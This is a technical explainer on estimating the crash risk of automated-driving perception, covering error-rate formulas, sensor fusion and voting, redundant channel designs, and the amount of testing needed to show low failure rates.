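A safety-relevant error still needs a dangerous moment to cause a crash. If the car loses sight of a vehicle that is pulling away, nothing happens. Oboril and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a potentially dangerous situation, meaning one in which the error would lead to a collision:

λ = Σ *pᵢ* × λₜ,ᵢ × *S*ₜ,ᵢ

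Here λ is the number of collisions per hour, *pᵢ* is the share of driving time in speed range *i*, λₜ,ᵢ is the hourly rate of errors of type *t* (misses or ghosts) in that range, and *S*ₜ,ᵢ is the probability of a situation in which that type of error is dangerous. The sum runs over both types and all speed ranges. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ, where a failure is a collision.

They applied the formula to cars following other cars on German motorways, using 150 hours of traffic that drones had filmed. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was closing in fast enough to reach it within five seconds. They considered only misses that could cause a collision with severe or fatal injuries.

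| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability of a dangerous situation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |

The products add up to 0.199, so about one severe miss in five would coincide with a dangerous situation. To reach an MTBF of a million hours, the car can have at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, severe misses per hour, which is one every 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on German motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours, so a car that met the million-hour target would be roughly eight times as safe as a human driver.

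The paper's introduction rounds the result to "below 10⁻⁵" without a unit, so it could be misread as a share of predictions. The results give it in errors per hour, where an error is one frame in which the system misses an object in a way that could cause a severe collision. Someone who took 10⁻⁵ as a per-prediction error rate would allow a car making 360,000 predictions an hour 3.6 errors an hour, which is 720,000 times the target of 5 × 10⁻⁶. A detector that makes 720 errors of any kind an hour meets the target only if at most one in 144 million of them is a severe miss.

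Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, using PointPillars, an academic lidar detector that finds about 90 percent of objects. In 1.4 hours of recorded driving, it had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. That is 12.1 missed frames an hour (the paper prints "errors/second" by mistake), which their model converts to a severe collision about every 25 minutes. They pessimistically assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit, and they expect a real car with several sensors to do much better. The recordings also came from a different dataset and were not made on motorways. The result illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how often any car on the road would crash.

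The estimate depends heavily on counting missed frames rather than separate misses, though. Three misses in 1.4 hours is about 2.1 an hour, and with that figure the same model gives a collision every 2.3 hours instead of every 25 minutes. Neither count is right, because the risk also depends on how long each miss lasts. Oboril and colleagues note that one miss of 500 frames and 100 misses of 5 frames give the same rate in their model but very different risks. A five-frame miss may end before the car needs to react, while a long one is long enough for the traffic ahead to brake.

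Another approach is to count encounters. For brief situations, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) multiplies four numbers: how often the car meets the situation per hour, the chance that it responds wrongly, the chance that a collision follows, and the chance that the collision causes an injury of a given severity. Suppose a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once in every 50 hours of driving, failing to react always causes a crash, and one crash in ten causes a severe injury. If the designers allow 10⁻⁹ severe injuries per hour from this situation, the car may fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters. A car that overlooks the stopped vehicle throughout 1 encounter in 500 would cause 4 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour, 4,000 times the limit.

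The same calculation can show that a complete failure is acceptable. By the framework's estimate, a tree falls between a car and the vehicle ahead of it about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the system never reacts, that adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. A per-prediction error rate doesn't capture this, because a missed tree and a missed stopped vehicle count equally.

### Are errors and dangerous situations independent?

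Oboril and colleagues multiply an average error rate by an average probability of danger, which is correct only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. They defend a related assumption, that the rate of misses doesn't depend on speed, by arguing that a car should never drive so fast that its safe braking distance exceeds the range of its sensors. That argument doesn't cover weather, darkness or heavy traffic.

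Two of the same researchers later worked on a more detailed model with Popov and Strigini of City St George's, University of London. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), the team acknowledges that an especially hazardous environment might also be especially hard to perceive, and that a perception failure may itself create a hazard. Heavy rain, for example, both lengthens braking distances and weakens lidar returns.

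Assuming that misses are independent of danger can underestimate collisions only by a limited factor. Suppose the car spends 20 percent of its time in dangerous situations, as in the German study, and misses objects ten times as often then as at other times. If the miss rate at other times is *r* per hour, the average rate is 0.8*r* + 0.2 × 10*r* = 2.8*r*, and the formula that assumes independence gives 0.2 × 2.8*r* = 0.56*r* collisions per hour. The true figure is 0.2 × 10*r* = 2*r*, about 3.6 times as many. Even if every miss happened in a dangerous situation, the true figure would be only five times the formula's result, because the formula already assumes that a fifth of misses happen in such situations.

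For rarer dangers, the formula can underestimate the collision rate by far more. If a dangerous situation takes up one hour in 1,000 and all the misses happen in that hour, the formula gives a thousandth of the true rate. A child running out from between parked cars at dusk is closer to this case than to that of a slow vehicle on a motorway.

The formula can also overestimate the risk. Vehicles are easier to detect when they are near, which is also when they are most dangerous, so misses would be less common in dangerous situations.

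Splitting the calculation by driving conditions, such as dry days and rainy nights, reduces the problem, since each condition then has its own error rate and probability of danger. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends either this split or deliberately pessimistic values when several probabilities depend on the same variable. But each condition needs enough data, and Oboril and colleagues found that even 150 hours of motorway traffic was too little to give a stable picture of how fast people drive.

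Human drivers also affect how often dangerous situations arise. A driverless car will be in them less often if it keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, but it may be in them more often if it brakes in ways other drivers don't expect.

### When a ghost causes a crash

A false alarm usually does harm by making the car brake when the driver behind can't stop in time. Vaicenavicius and colleagues analysed a road where nobody follows the car, so false alarms could make it useless but never unsafe. For motorways with following traffic, Oboril and colleagues calculate that a false alarm has to last more than a second and keep the car braking hard throughout to have noticeable consequences. At 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm can cause a severe collision only if the driver behind is less than 20 metres away, a gap of about half a second.

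The one-second limit is consistent with the threshold Oboril and colleagues use for severe injury, a speed difference above 30 km/h at impact. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared loses 29 km/h in a second. They judged ghosts to be much less important than misses in this traffic and left ghosts out of the German figures.

Some ghosts last far longer than a second. Kaul and colleagues describe one that stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The car was travelling at about 8 metres per second and would have braked gently, at no more than 1.6 metres per second squared, but it would have lost 7.2 metres per second in total. Measured by total speed lost, a 12-second ghost that called for gentle braking scored almost twice as high as a 1.5-second ghost that called for braking at 6.4 metres per second squared. Total speed lost is a reasonable measure of disruption but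 a misleading measure of crash risk, because the driver behind has much more trouble with short, hard braking than with long, gentle braking.

The number of ghosts also depends on the threshold. On nuScenes, Kaul and colleagues counted 3,440 ghost cars from the detector that fuses camera and lidar, compared with 36,239 and 40,172 from two lidar-only systems. The fused detector also missed more real cars, 3,865 compared with 3,252 and 3,554. All three systems kept every detection with a confidence above 0.1, but their scores were calibrated differently, so the same threshold was stricter for some than for others. Some of the difference may therefore come from the trade-off between misses and ghosts rather than from better sensing.

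At junctions, a ghost vehicle can cause a crash without any hard braking. Nascimento and colleagues simulated a car that looks for a gap in the crossing traffic and adjusts its speed to arrive in the middle of it. A ghost can make the car reject a safe gap and time its approach for a worse one. In their simulations, ghosts multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.2, even though no vehicle was following the car.

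### Which failures matter most in simulation?

In the junction experiment, misses did more harm than ghosts. About 1 percent of the runs without added errors ended in a collision, and each kind of error changed those odds by a different factor:

| Error | Odds of a collision, compared with no added error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | × 5.2 |
| Blind region to one side | × 4.9 |
| All directions off by 5 to 25 degrees | × 2.5 |
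| Ghost vehicle | × 2.2 |
| Information arrives late | × 1.8 |
| Distances wrong | × 1.5 (could be chance) |

The effects varied widely around these averages. A delay of about 0.3 seconds had no clear effect on collisions, while one of about 0.6 seconds tripled the odds. Missing or inventing the first of the five crossing vehicles multiplied the odds by 6.1, but the same errors for the third vehicle cut them to about a quarter of the normal level. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the speeds and positions they chose for the vehicles. The ranking is therefore specific to one junction and one simple controller. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that the same error can be harmful or harmless depending on which object it affects.

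Popov and colleagues asked whether perception matters more than the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to what the car perceives. In their model, a car moves at random between eight states, such as driving fast between junctions with or without a need to brake. The rates of these moves come from recorded traffic. When the car has to brake, it may overlook the hazard for a while, or see it and respond badly. They calculated the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving.

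With a perfect driving policy and 1 hazard in 1,000 overlooked, the chance of a serious accident was 0.1 percent. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2 percent. Popov and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the driving policy matters most. This conclusion is in tension with the earlier model, in which Oboril and colleagues left out planning errors because they held that formal driving rules can prevent them. Piazzoni and colleagues also saw a failure that perception did not cause, when the Apollo driving software could not cope with a pedestrian standing in the road even though it had her exact position.

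However, the comparison depends on choices by Popov and colleagues, who took the rates of braking situations from data but varied the failure rates over plausible ranges. A probability per hazard is also not directly comparable with a rate over time. The model assumes that the car always notices an overlooked hazard eventually, typically within one to three seconds, and in the perception experiment no accident can happen before it does. These assumptions make a miss as long as the 16-second one that Kaul and colleagues found very unlikely in the model.

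The accident rate depends heavily on what happens after a miss. In the model, a car driving fast between junctions starts to brake for a hazard about 170 times an hour, so a detector that misses 1 hazard in 1,000 will miss one roughly every six hours. The car has a serious accident only about once in 9 million hours, so on the order of one missed hazard in a million leads to a serious accident. If one in a hundred did, the same detector would cause a serious accident about every 600 hours. Popov and colleagues write that it might be impossible to measure accurately how often hazards turn into accidents.

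## How do two or three sensors combine into one judgement?

A camera and a lidar covering the same stretch of road sometimes give different readings, which the car must combine into one judgement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the best available judgement if engineers know how often each sensor is wrong.

### Two reports about one pedestrian

Suppose 1 percent of the places the car checks contain a pedestrian. The camera detects 95 percent of pedestrians and falsely reports a pedestrian in 1 percent of empty places. The lidar detects 90 percent of pedestrians and falsely reports a pedestrian in 2 percent of empty places.

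The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before either sensor reports, the odds of a pedestrian are 1 to 99. Each report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that report if a pedestrian is there divided by its probability if the place is empty. The ratio is 0.95/0.01 = 95 for a camera report and 0.90/0.02 = 45 for a lidar report. If both sensors report a pedestrian, the odds are

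1/99 × 95 × 45 = 43,

which is a probability of 43/44, or about 98 percent.

A sensor's failure to report a pedestrian is evidence too. The lidar reports nothing for 10 percent of real pedestrians and 98 percent of empty places, a ratio of 0.10/0.98 = 0.102. If the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar does not, the odds of a pedestrian being there are 1/99 × 95 × 0.102 = 0.098, a probability of about 9 percent. In a car with no lidar, the probability after the same camera report would be 49 percent.

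Counting cases gives the same results. Of 10,000 places, 100 contain a pedestrian, and on average the reports are as follows:

| Who reports a pedestrian | Places with one | Empty places | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5 | 2 | 98% |
| Camera only | 9.5 | 97 | 9% |
| Lidar only | 4.5 | 196 | 2% |
| Neither | 0.5 | 9,605 | 0.005% |

The result also depends heavily on how common pedestrians are. On a motorway where only one place in 100,000 contains a pedestrian, the probability that one is present is 0.01 percent if the camera reports a pedestrian and the lidar does not, and still only about 4 percent if both do.

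### Why a car may slow down at 9 percent

A car should respond to a pedestrian detection that is probably false if ignoring a real pedestrian would do far more harm than reacting to a false one. In an invented example, hitting a pedestrian does 1,000 units of harm, a needless gentle slowdown does 1, and needless emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end crash, does 200. If the probability that a pedestrian is there is 9 percent, driving on has an expected harm of 0.09 × 1,000 = 90. Slowing gently has an expected harm of 0.91 × 1, or about 1, provided it leaves enough time to brake harder later. Emergency braking has an expected harm of 0.91 × 200 = 182. The car should therefore slow down gently but not brake hard.

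The car should react once the odds that a pedestrian is present exceed the harm of a needless reaction divided by the harm of a collision. With these figures, this threshold is 1 to 1,000 for slowing and 1 to 5 for emergency braking. When both sensors report a pedestrian, the odds are 43 to 1, so the car should brake hard. On the motorway, it should ignore the unconfirmed camera report.

Slowing also gives the sensors more time to collect data. The lidar receives more points from a pedestrian as the car gets closer, so it may soon confirm the camera's detection or make it much less likely to be correct.

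### When multiplying the evidence is wrong

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the sensors' errors are independent given the truth. If a pedestrian is there, a camera miss must not make a lidar miss more likely, and if no pedestrian is there, a false detection by the camera must not make one by the lidar more likely. The sensors' reports will still tend to agree, because both sensors respond to the same real pedestrians.

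Statues and shop mannequins could fool both sensors. Suppose that when the camera reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the lidar does too half the time instead of 2 percent of the time. The chance that both report a pedestrian in an empty place rises from 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. After two reports, the odds that a pedestrian is present fall from 43 to 1.7, and the probability from 98 to 63 percent, even though each sensor is as accurate as before. Only measurements on real roads can show how often sensors share their errors.

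### Voting

Engineers often prefer a simple vote, in which each sensing channel answers yes or no and a fixed rule decides. Suppose each channel misses 1 real object in 500 and reports a ghost in 1 empty place in 500, and all errors are independent:

| The car reacts if an object is reported by | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| the only sensor | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| either of two | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 250 |
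| both of two | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250,000 |
| any of three | 1 in 125 million | 1 in 167 |
| at least two of three | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 83,000 |

A rule for combining two sensors can nearly eliminate one type of error, but it doubles the other. A two-of-three vote reduces both. It fails only when at least two sensors are wrong, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the error rate of each sensor. For *p* = 0.002, that is 1.2 in 100,000.

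Voting also helps when a channel misses an object for so long that tracking can't fill the gap. If a car meets 100 objects an hour and each of its three channels independently misses 1 in 500 of them completely, a two-of-three vote misses one object about every 830 hours, compared with every five hours for a single channel.

The vote is a special case of Bayes' rule. When all channels are equally reliable, each channel that reports an object multiplies the odds that one is present by 0.998/0.002 = 499, and each channel that reports nothing divides them by 499. One channel that reports nothing therefore cancels one that reports an object. If two of three channels report an object, the net effect is that of a single report, which raises a prior probability of 1 percent to 83 percent. If only one does, the probability falls to 0.002 percent.

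A vote is less suitable when the channels have unequal error rates. If the rates are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the two-of-three rule fails with probability *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃. Two channels with an error rate of 0.2 percent and a third with 5 percent, such as a radar that detects pedestrians poorly, give 1 failure in 4,900. That is 17 times as many as with three good channels, because nearly all the failures now involve an error in the weak channel. Bayes' rule would give that channel less weight.

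Engineers also have to estimate these rates from limited tests. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. The calculation adds one miss and two encounters to each count, so it doesn't treat the first sensor as perfect. The estimated miss rates are then 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the misses are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000.

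### Combining data, features or judgements

A vote combines finished judgements, but software can also combine the sensors' raw data earlier, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the camera pixel that shows the same spot. A single network then processes the coloured points, using information from both sensors. The software must know precisely where each sensor points, though. If a camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, the colours are off by almost 90 centimetres at 50 metres.

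Many current detectors fuse features, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates before it gives an answer. In BEVFusion, a widely used design, separate camera and lidar networks each produce a grid of features covering the area around the car, seen from above. The camera network has to estimate how far away each part of the image is in order to place it on the grid. The software then stacks the two grids, and another network finds objects in the combined grid.

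Fusing camera and lidar features improves accuracy. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on the nuScenes driving data by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. Camera-only detectors scored 41 to 48, lidar-only detectors 60 to 66 and fused detectors 64 to 71. Adding cameras to one design, TransFusion, raised its score from 65.5 to 68.9 overall, from 86.1 to 88.4 for pedestrians and from 44.2 to 52.9 for bicycles.

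Combining sensors helps partly because it uses faint evidence that separate channels would discard. Suppose the camera and the lidar each give a half-hidden pedestrian a calibrated probability of 0.4, and each channel drops everything below 0.5. A vote between them would miss the pedestrian. But if the prior probability was 1 percent, each score represents a likelihood ratio of 66, and together they give odds of 66 × 66/99 = 44, or a probability of 98 percent. Separate channels can keep this information by passing on their probabilities instead of a yes or no, as long as the probabilities are well calibrated and the errors are independent.

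Fusing sensor data early makes the system harder to check. A fused network gives only one output, so engineers can't measure how often the camera would have detected what the lidar missed, or multiply the two sensors' error rates. They have to test the network as a whole. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that validating each software update to a fused system would take hundreds of millions of hours of data, compared with tens of thousands for separate channels. Mobileye sells systems with separate channels, and the lower figure depends on the channels' errors being independent.

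In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, add that a network trained on all sensors at once may not learn to use them all. Their example has three sensors that each err independently with probability ε. Two of them, representing radar and lidar, give the answer directly. The third, representing the camera, gives it in a scrambled form that takes a network much longer to learn. Training on each sensor separately and then taking a majority vote reaches an error rate proportional to ε². A single network trained on all three stays at an error rate of ε for a training time of about *T*/ε, where *T* is the time needed to learn the camera alone. For ε = 0.002, that is 500 times *T*.

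This is probably because a network that copies the two easy sensors is already right nearly all the time. It can learn to use the camera only from the rare examples in which they disagree. Without a third sensor, it has to guess when they disagree, and its total error is 0.002² + ½ × 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 = 0.002, the same as with one sensor.

### What happens when a fused detector loses a sensor

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz built their example to show the problem, but tests of real detectors point the same way. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, removed one sensor's data from three detectors and measured their mAP:

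| Detector | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion found almost nothing, although its cameras were working perfectly. Detectors that use only cameras score above 40 on nuScenes, so the images contain enough information to do far better. Essl and colleagues' modified version, SB-BEVFusion, averages the camera and lidar grids when both exist and otherwise passes on the one that is left. They trained it on a mixture of examples with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone, and this did not reduce its accuracy when both sensors were working.

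Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) found in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* that the detectors they started from fell to a mean average precision (mAP) of 0 without lidar. They give two reasons. During training, the network comes to rely on the lidar and neglect the cameras. When the lidar fails, its empty or corrupted grid still enters the combined grid, so the following layers receive numbers unlike those in training.

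Zhang and colleagues added a second camera path that doesn't use lidar and trained it first. They then trained the whole system with the lidar missing in a quarter of the examples and the cameras missing in another quarter. Without lidar, the best of their detectors scored 34.7. With both sensors working, the changes raised scores by up to 1.4 points. *MambaFusion* (2026) also describes a detector trained with missing sensors, which kept 85 percent of its mAP without cameras and 67 percent without lidar.

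Sadeghian and colleagues also tested partial failures. BEVFusion's mAP fell from 67.9 to 46.4 when the lidar covered only half the circle around the car, and to 41.5 when it covered a third. Either losing the front camera or masking half of the image pixels on each object lowered it only to 65.9. With no lidar, BEVFusion scored 12.4 in these tests. Two different designs are called BEVFusion, which may explain some of the difference from the near-zero scores that the other two teams found.

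Sensors that still work but deliver bad data may be harder to handle than missing ones. Essl and colleagues also use a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for errors in position, size and speed. SB-BEVFusion scored 0.70 with lidar and cameras, and the same with lidar alone. In the heaviest test labelled "camera fog", it scored 0.36, about half its score without cameras. If the simulated fog affected only the images, as the label suggests, the detector would have done better to ignore the cameras, but its training had taught it to cope with missing sensors, not to recognise bad data.

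*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) describes a system with one decoder that uses camera features, another that uses lidar features and a third that uses both. For each possible object, a small network picks a decoder according to the quality of the data.

When each sensor has its own channel, a dead lidar can't corrupt the camera's detections. But if one of three channels fails and the car still requires two reports, both remaining channels must detect an object for it to count. The miss rate then rises from 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 250, twice as high as with a single sensor. The car therefore has to detect the failure and either switch to a different voting rule or stop.

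### BMW's majority vote

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which BMW engineers wrote with outside safety specialists, describes a simplified version of the system's design.

A comfort channel, which fuses data from all the sensors, normally drives the car. Three safety channels run alongside it, one each for camera, lidar and radar. Each safety channel tracks objects, works out the distance the car must keep at its current speed, and requests emergency braking if an object in the lane is closer than that. The car brakes if at least two channels request it and the comfort channel has not already responded sufficiently. In the actual product, the car switches to a safe fallback path when two or more safety limits are violated.

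This design has the accuracy of fused data for ordinary driving, and engineers can still test the three safety channels separately. The developers train the three channels' networks on separate datasets to make shared errors less likely.

With a two-of-three vote and independent errors, the car would meet the framework's limit of 5 failures in 10 million encounters even if each channel missed 1 in 2,450 stopped vehicles that partly block the lane. If each channel missed 1 in 500, the car would fail 24 times as often as the limit allows.

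The framework measures how far away each channel first detects the vehicle accurately, not only whether it does, because a late detection can still prevent a crash or make it milder. A two-of-three vote uses the middle distance. If the camera detects the vehicle at 90 metres, the lidar at 70 and the radar at 40, two channels agree from 70 metres.

### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye has built one subsystem that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with radar and lidar alone. It describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' miss probabilities. This is the "either of two" rule, so the product is correct only if the misses are independent, and the rule produces twice as many ghosts as one subsystem alone if both have the same ghost rate.

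Voting also requires a yes-or-no question. Three systems that each estimate the position and curve of the lane ahead will give three slightly different answers, so there is no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz therefore propose a Primary system that estimates the lane, a Guardian that checks whether the estimate is valid, and a Fallback that makes its own estimate. The car follows the Primary's estimate if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's otherwise.

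If only one of the Primary, Guardian and Fallback fails, the car still follows a correct estimate. When the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its estimate and the Fallback takes over. The Fallback also takes over, with a correct estimate, when the Guardian wrongly rejects a good one. When only the Fallback is wrong, the car does not use it. Any two failures lead to a wrong lane estimate, so if errors are independent, the failure rate is the same as for a two-of-three vote, or 1.2 in 100,000 if each component fails 1 time in 500.

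For a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, the design uses a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, a camera is the Primary, a radar is the Guardian and a lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them.

### The Safety Shell

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design in which every channel is a complete driving system with its own picture of the surroundings and its own planned path. The software checks each planned path against every channel's picture. If any picture shows a path leading to unacceptable risk, the software calculates how long the car can follow that path before only emergency braking can avoid the danger.

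While plenty of time is left, the car keeps its preferred channel, because the channel may correct itself or the danger may be a false detection. An alternative channel may take over once the time left falls to that channel's limit, if its own path is safe. In one simulated case, the first channel wrongly placed a pedestrian far from the road, while the second correctly detected that she was about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the car stayed with the first channel. A tenth of a second later, the time left reached the second channel's limit of 1.5 seconds, and the car switched to that channel and continued its journey. Emergency braking starts only when 0.4 seconds or less remain and no channel offers a safe path.

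Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with other designs in simulations at 29 to 90 km/h. When the first channel missed a pedestrian or vehicle, a car with only that channel always crashed, while every design with a second view of the surroundings avoided the collision. When the first two channels made the same mistake, all two-channel designs crashed every time, including the two-channel Safety Shell. The three-channel Safety Shell had no collisions.

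A two-of-three vote would not have braked in those cases, because only one channel detected the object. The Safety Shell uses an "any of three" rule, so it responds to a danger that any one channel detects. This would normally produce many false alarms, but most have little effect here because another channel can drive around the supposed object. When a pedestrian was falsely detected in the lane, the Safety Shell braked at no more than 0.2 metres per second squared on average and continued. A simpler design, with one main channel and one monitor, braked at 8 metres per second squared and did not continue.

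These results show how the rules behave, but not how often a real car would crash, because the channels predicted other road users' movements perfectly apart from the errors that Hanselaar and colleagues added, and there were only ten types of test. The researchers also point out that nobody has a method for measuring how different two channels are, and so how often both would make the same mistake.

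### Splitting a safety requirement between channels

Redundancy could also make development cheaper if each channel needed less rigorous engineering. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics and software, gives each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A, the least strict, to D. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) puts the limit for level D at 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. One of the paper's example designs meets a level D requirement with three copies of the driving system at level B and a voter at level D.

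The standard calls this splitting decomposition and allows lower levels only if each channel meets the original requirement by itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains why BMW's channels don't qualify. The car must avoid hitting the partly blocking vehicle, and a camera channel that sometimes overlooks such vehicles can't meet that requirement alone. The requirement has level B, so all three channels must keep level B, even though the vote would correct for a software fault in any one of them.

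There is a good reason for the condition. If each channel misses 1 object in 500, then in about 1 encounter in 170 at least one channel has missed the object. A software fault that blinds either of the others at that moment makes the vote fail. But engineers can calculate the probability of such a coincidence, just as they do for hardware failures. The framework presents the condition as a limitation of the standard, which treats a channel that misses one object in a million the same as one that misses one in ten.

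## How can so low an error rate be shown, and what do independent sensors save?

To show that a detector is wrong less than once in 500 predictions, engineers need about 1,500 independent predictions without an error. If the true error rate were *p*, the detector would get one prediction right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* predictions in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers choose *n* so that this probability is at most 5 percent. If the detector then gets through the test without an error, either its rate is below *p* or it had at least 20-to-1 luck. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost equal to *e*^(−*np*), so the condition becomes

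*n* ≥ −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

If a system makes no errors in a test of length N, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/N. For 99.99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2. At 95 percent confidence, one error during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, and two errors raise it to 6.3.

Passing a test of only 1/*p* trials is weak evidence that a system's failure rate is below *p*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a system with failure rate *p* has at least a 13 percent chance of completing that many trials without a failure, and for small *p* the chance is about 37 percent. Good systems can also fail the longer test of 3/*p* trials. A system with half the permitted failure rate *p* completes it without a failure only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate does so 74 percent of the time.

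Showing an error rate of one in 500 takes little testing, as long as the 1,500 predictions come from separate scenes. The amount of testing becomes a problem at the much lower rates that matter for deaths.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule of three to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and there could be no deaths in that time. The result would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver. A car exactly as safe as that driver would have a 5 percent chance of passing.

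Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions. To know the death rate to within 20 percent, a developer has to see enough deaths for chance to even out. The uncertainty of a count *x* is about 1.96/√*x* of its size, which falls to 0.2 at 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. To show that a car is better than a human when it really is 20 percent better takes even more. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles:

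| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than for humans, with no event in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is lower, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the car is only 5 percent better than a human driver, the distance needed to detect a difference in deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

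In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one participant asked why the calculation stops at 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But customers would already be using a fleet that large, so the evidence would come after the decision to sell the cars.

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US cities by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. RAND's figure assumes a single unchanged system and no deaths, and its benchmark covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The distance is long enough to be informative about injuries. Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that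 over about 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes.

The RAND calculation leaves out what engineers already know about a car before the test miles begin. Another participant in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion argued that driving should add to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose that, from earlier tests, they see an 80 percent chance that their car causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a 20 percent chance that it causes 2. The better car would cover 100 million miles without a death 82 percent of the time, and the worse one 14 percent. If nobody dies over that distance, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they have the better car from 80 to 96 percent. The test takes about a third of RAND's distance, but its result depends on the accuracy of the initial 80 percent estimate.

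### Labelled frames without a fatal error

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...?*, did the same calculation for a camera network that engineers test on labelled images. They arrived at 1.5 trillion frames in the best case and 23,000 trillion in the worst:

| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance a human drives per fatal accident caused | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
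| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for confidence | 3 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| How much safer than a human the car must be | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the permitted risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

In the best case, 250 million kilometres at one frame every 10 metres is 25 billion frames. The factor for confidence triples this to 75 billion, the tenfold safety target raises it to 750 billion, and the half share for perception doubles it to 1.5 trillion. The test would show that fewer than one frame in 500 billion contains an error that kills someone.

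Only the first row, the 4 deaths per billion kilometres on German roads in 2019, is based on statistics. Gottschalk and colleagues chose the safety targets and perception's share themselves, and they call for a public debate about them. The frame spacing is also a guess. They argue that a safe moment is weak evidence that the road 10 metres further on is safe, but a car waiting at the roadside can stay in view for much more than 10 metres, so neighbouring frames may still share an error. They also count frames with nobody in sight, because leaving them out would require proof that software can recognise a harmless scene.

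At five minutes of work per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Testing for injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of frames by a factor of about 100.

### How independent channels shorten the test

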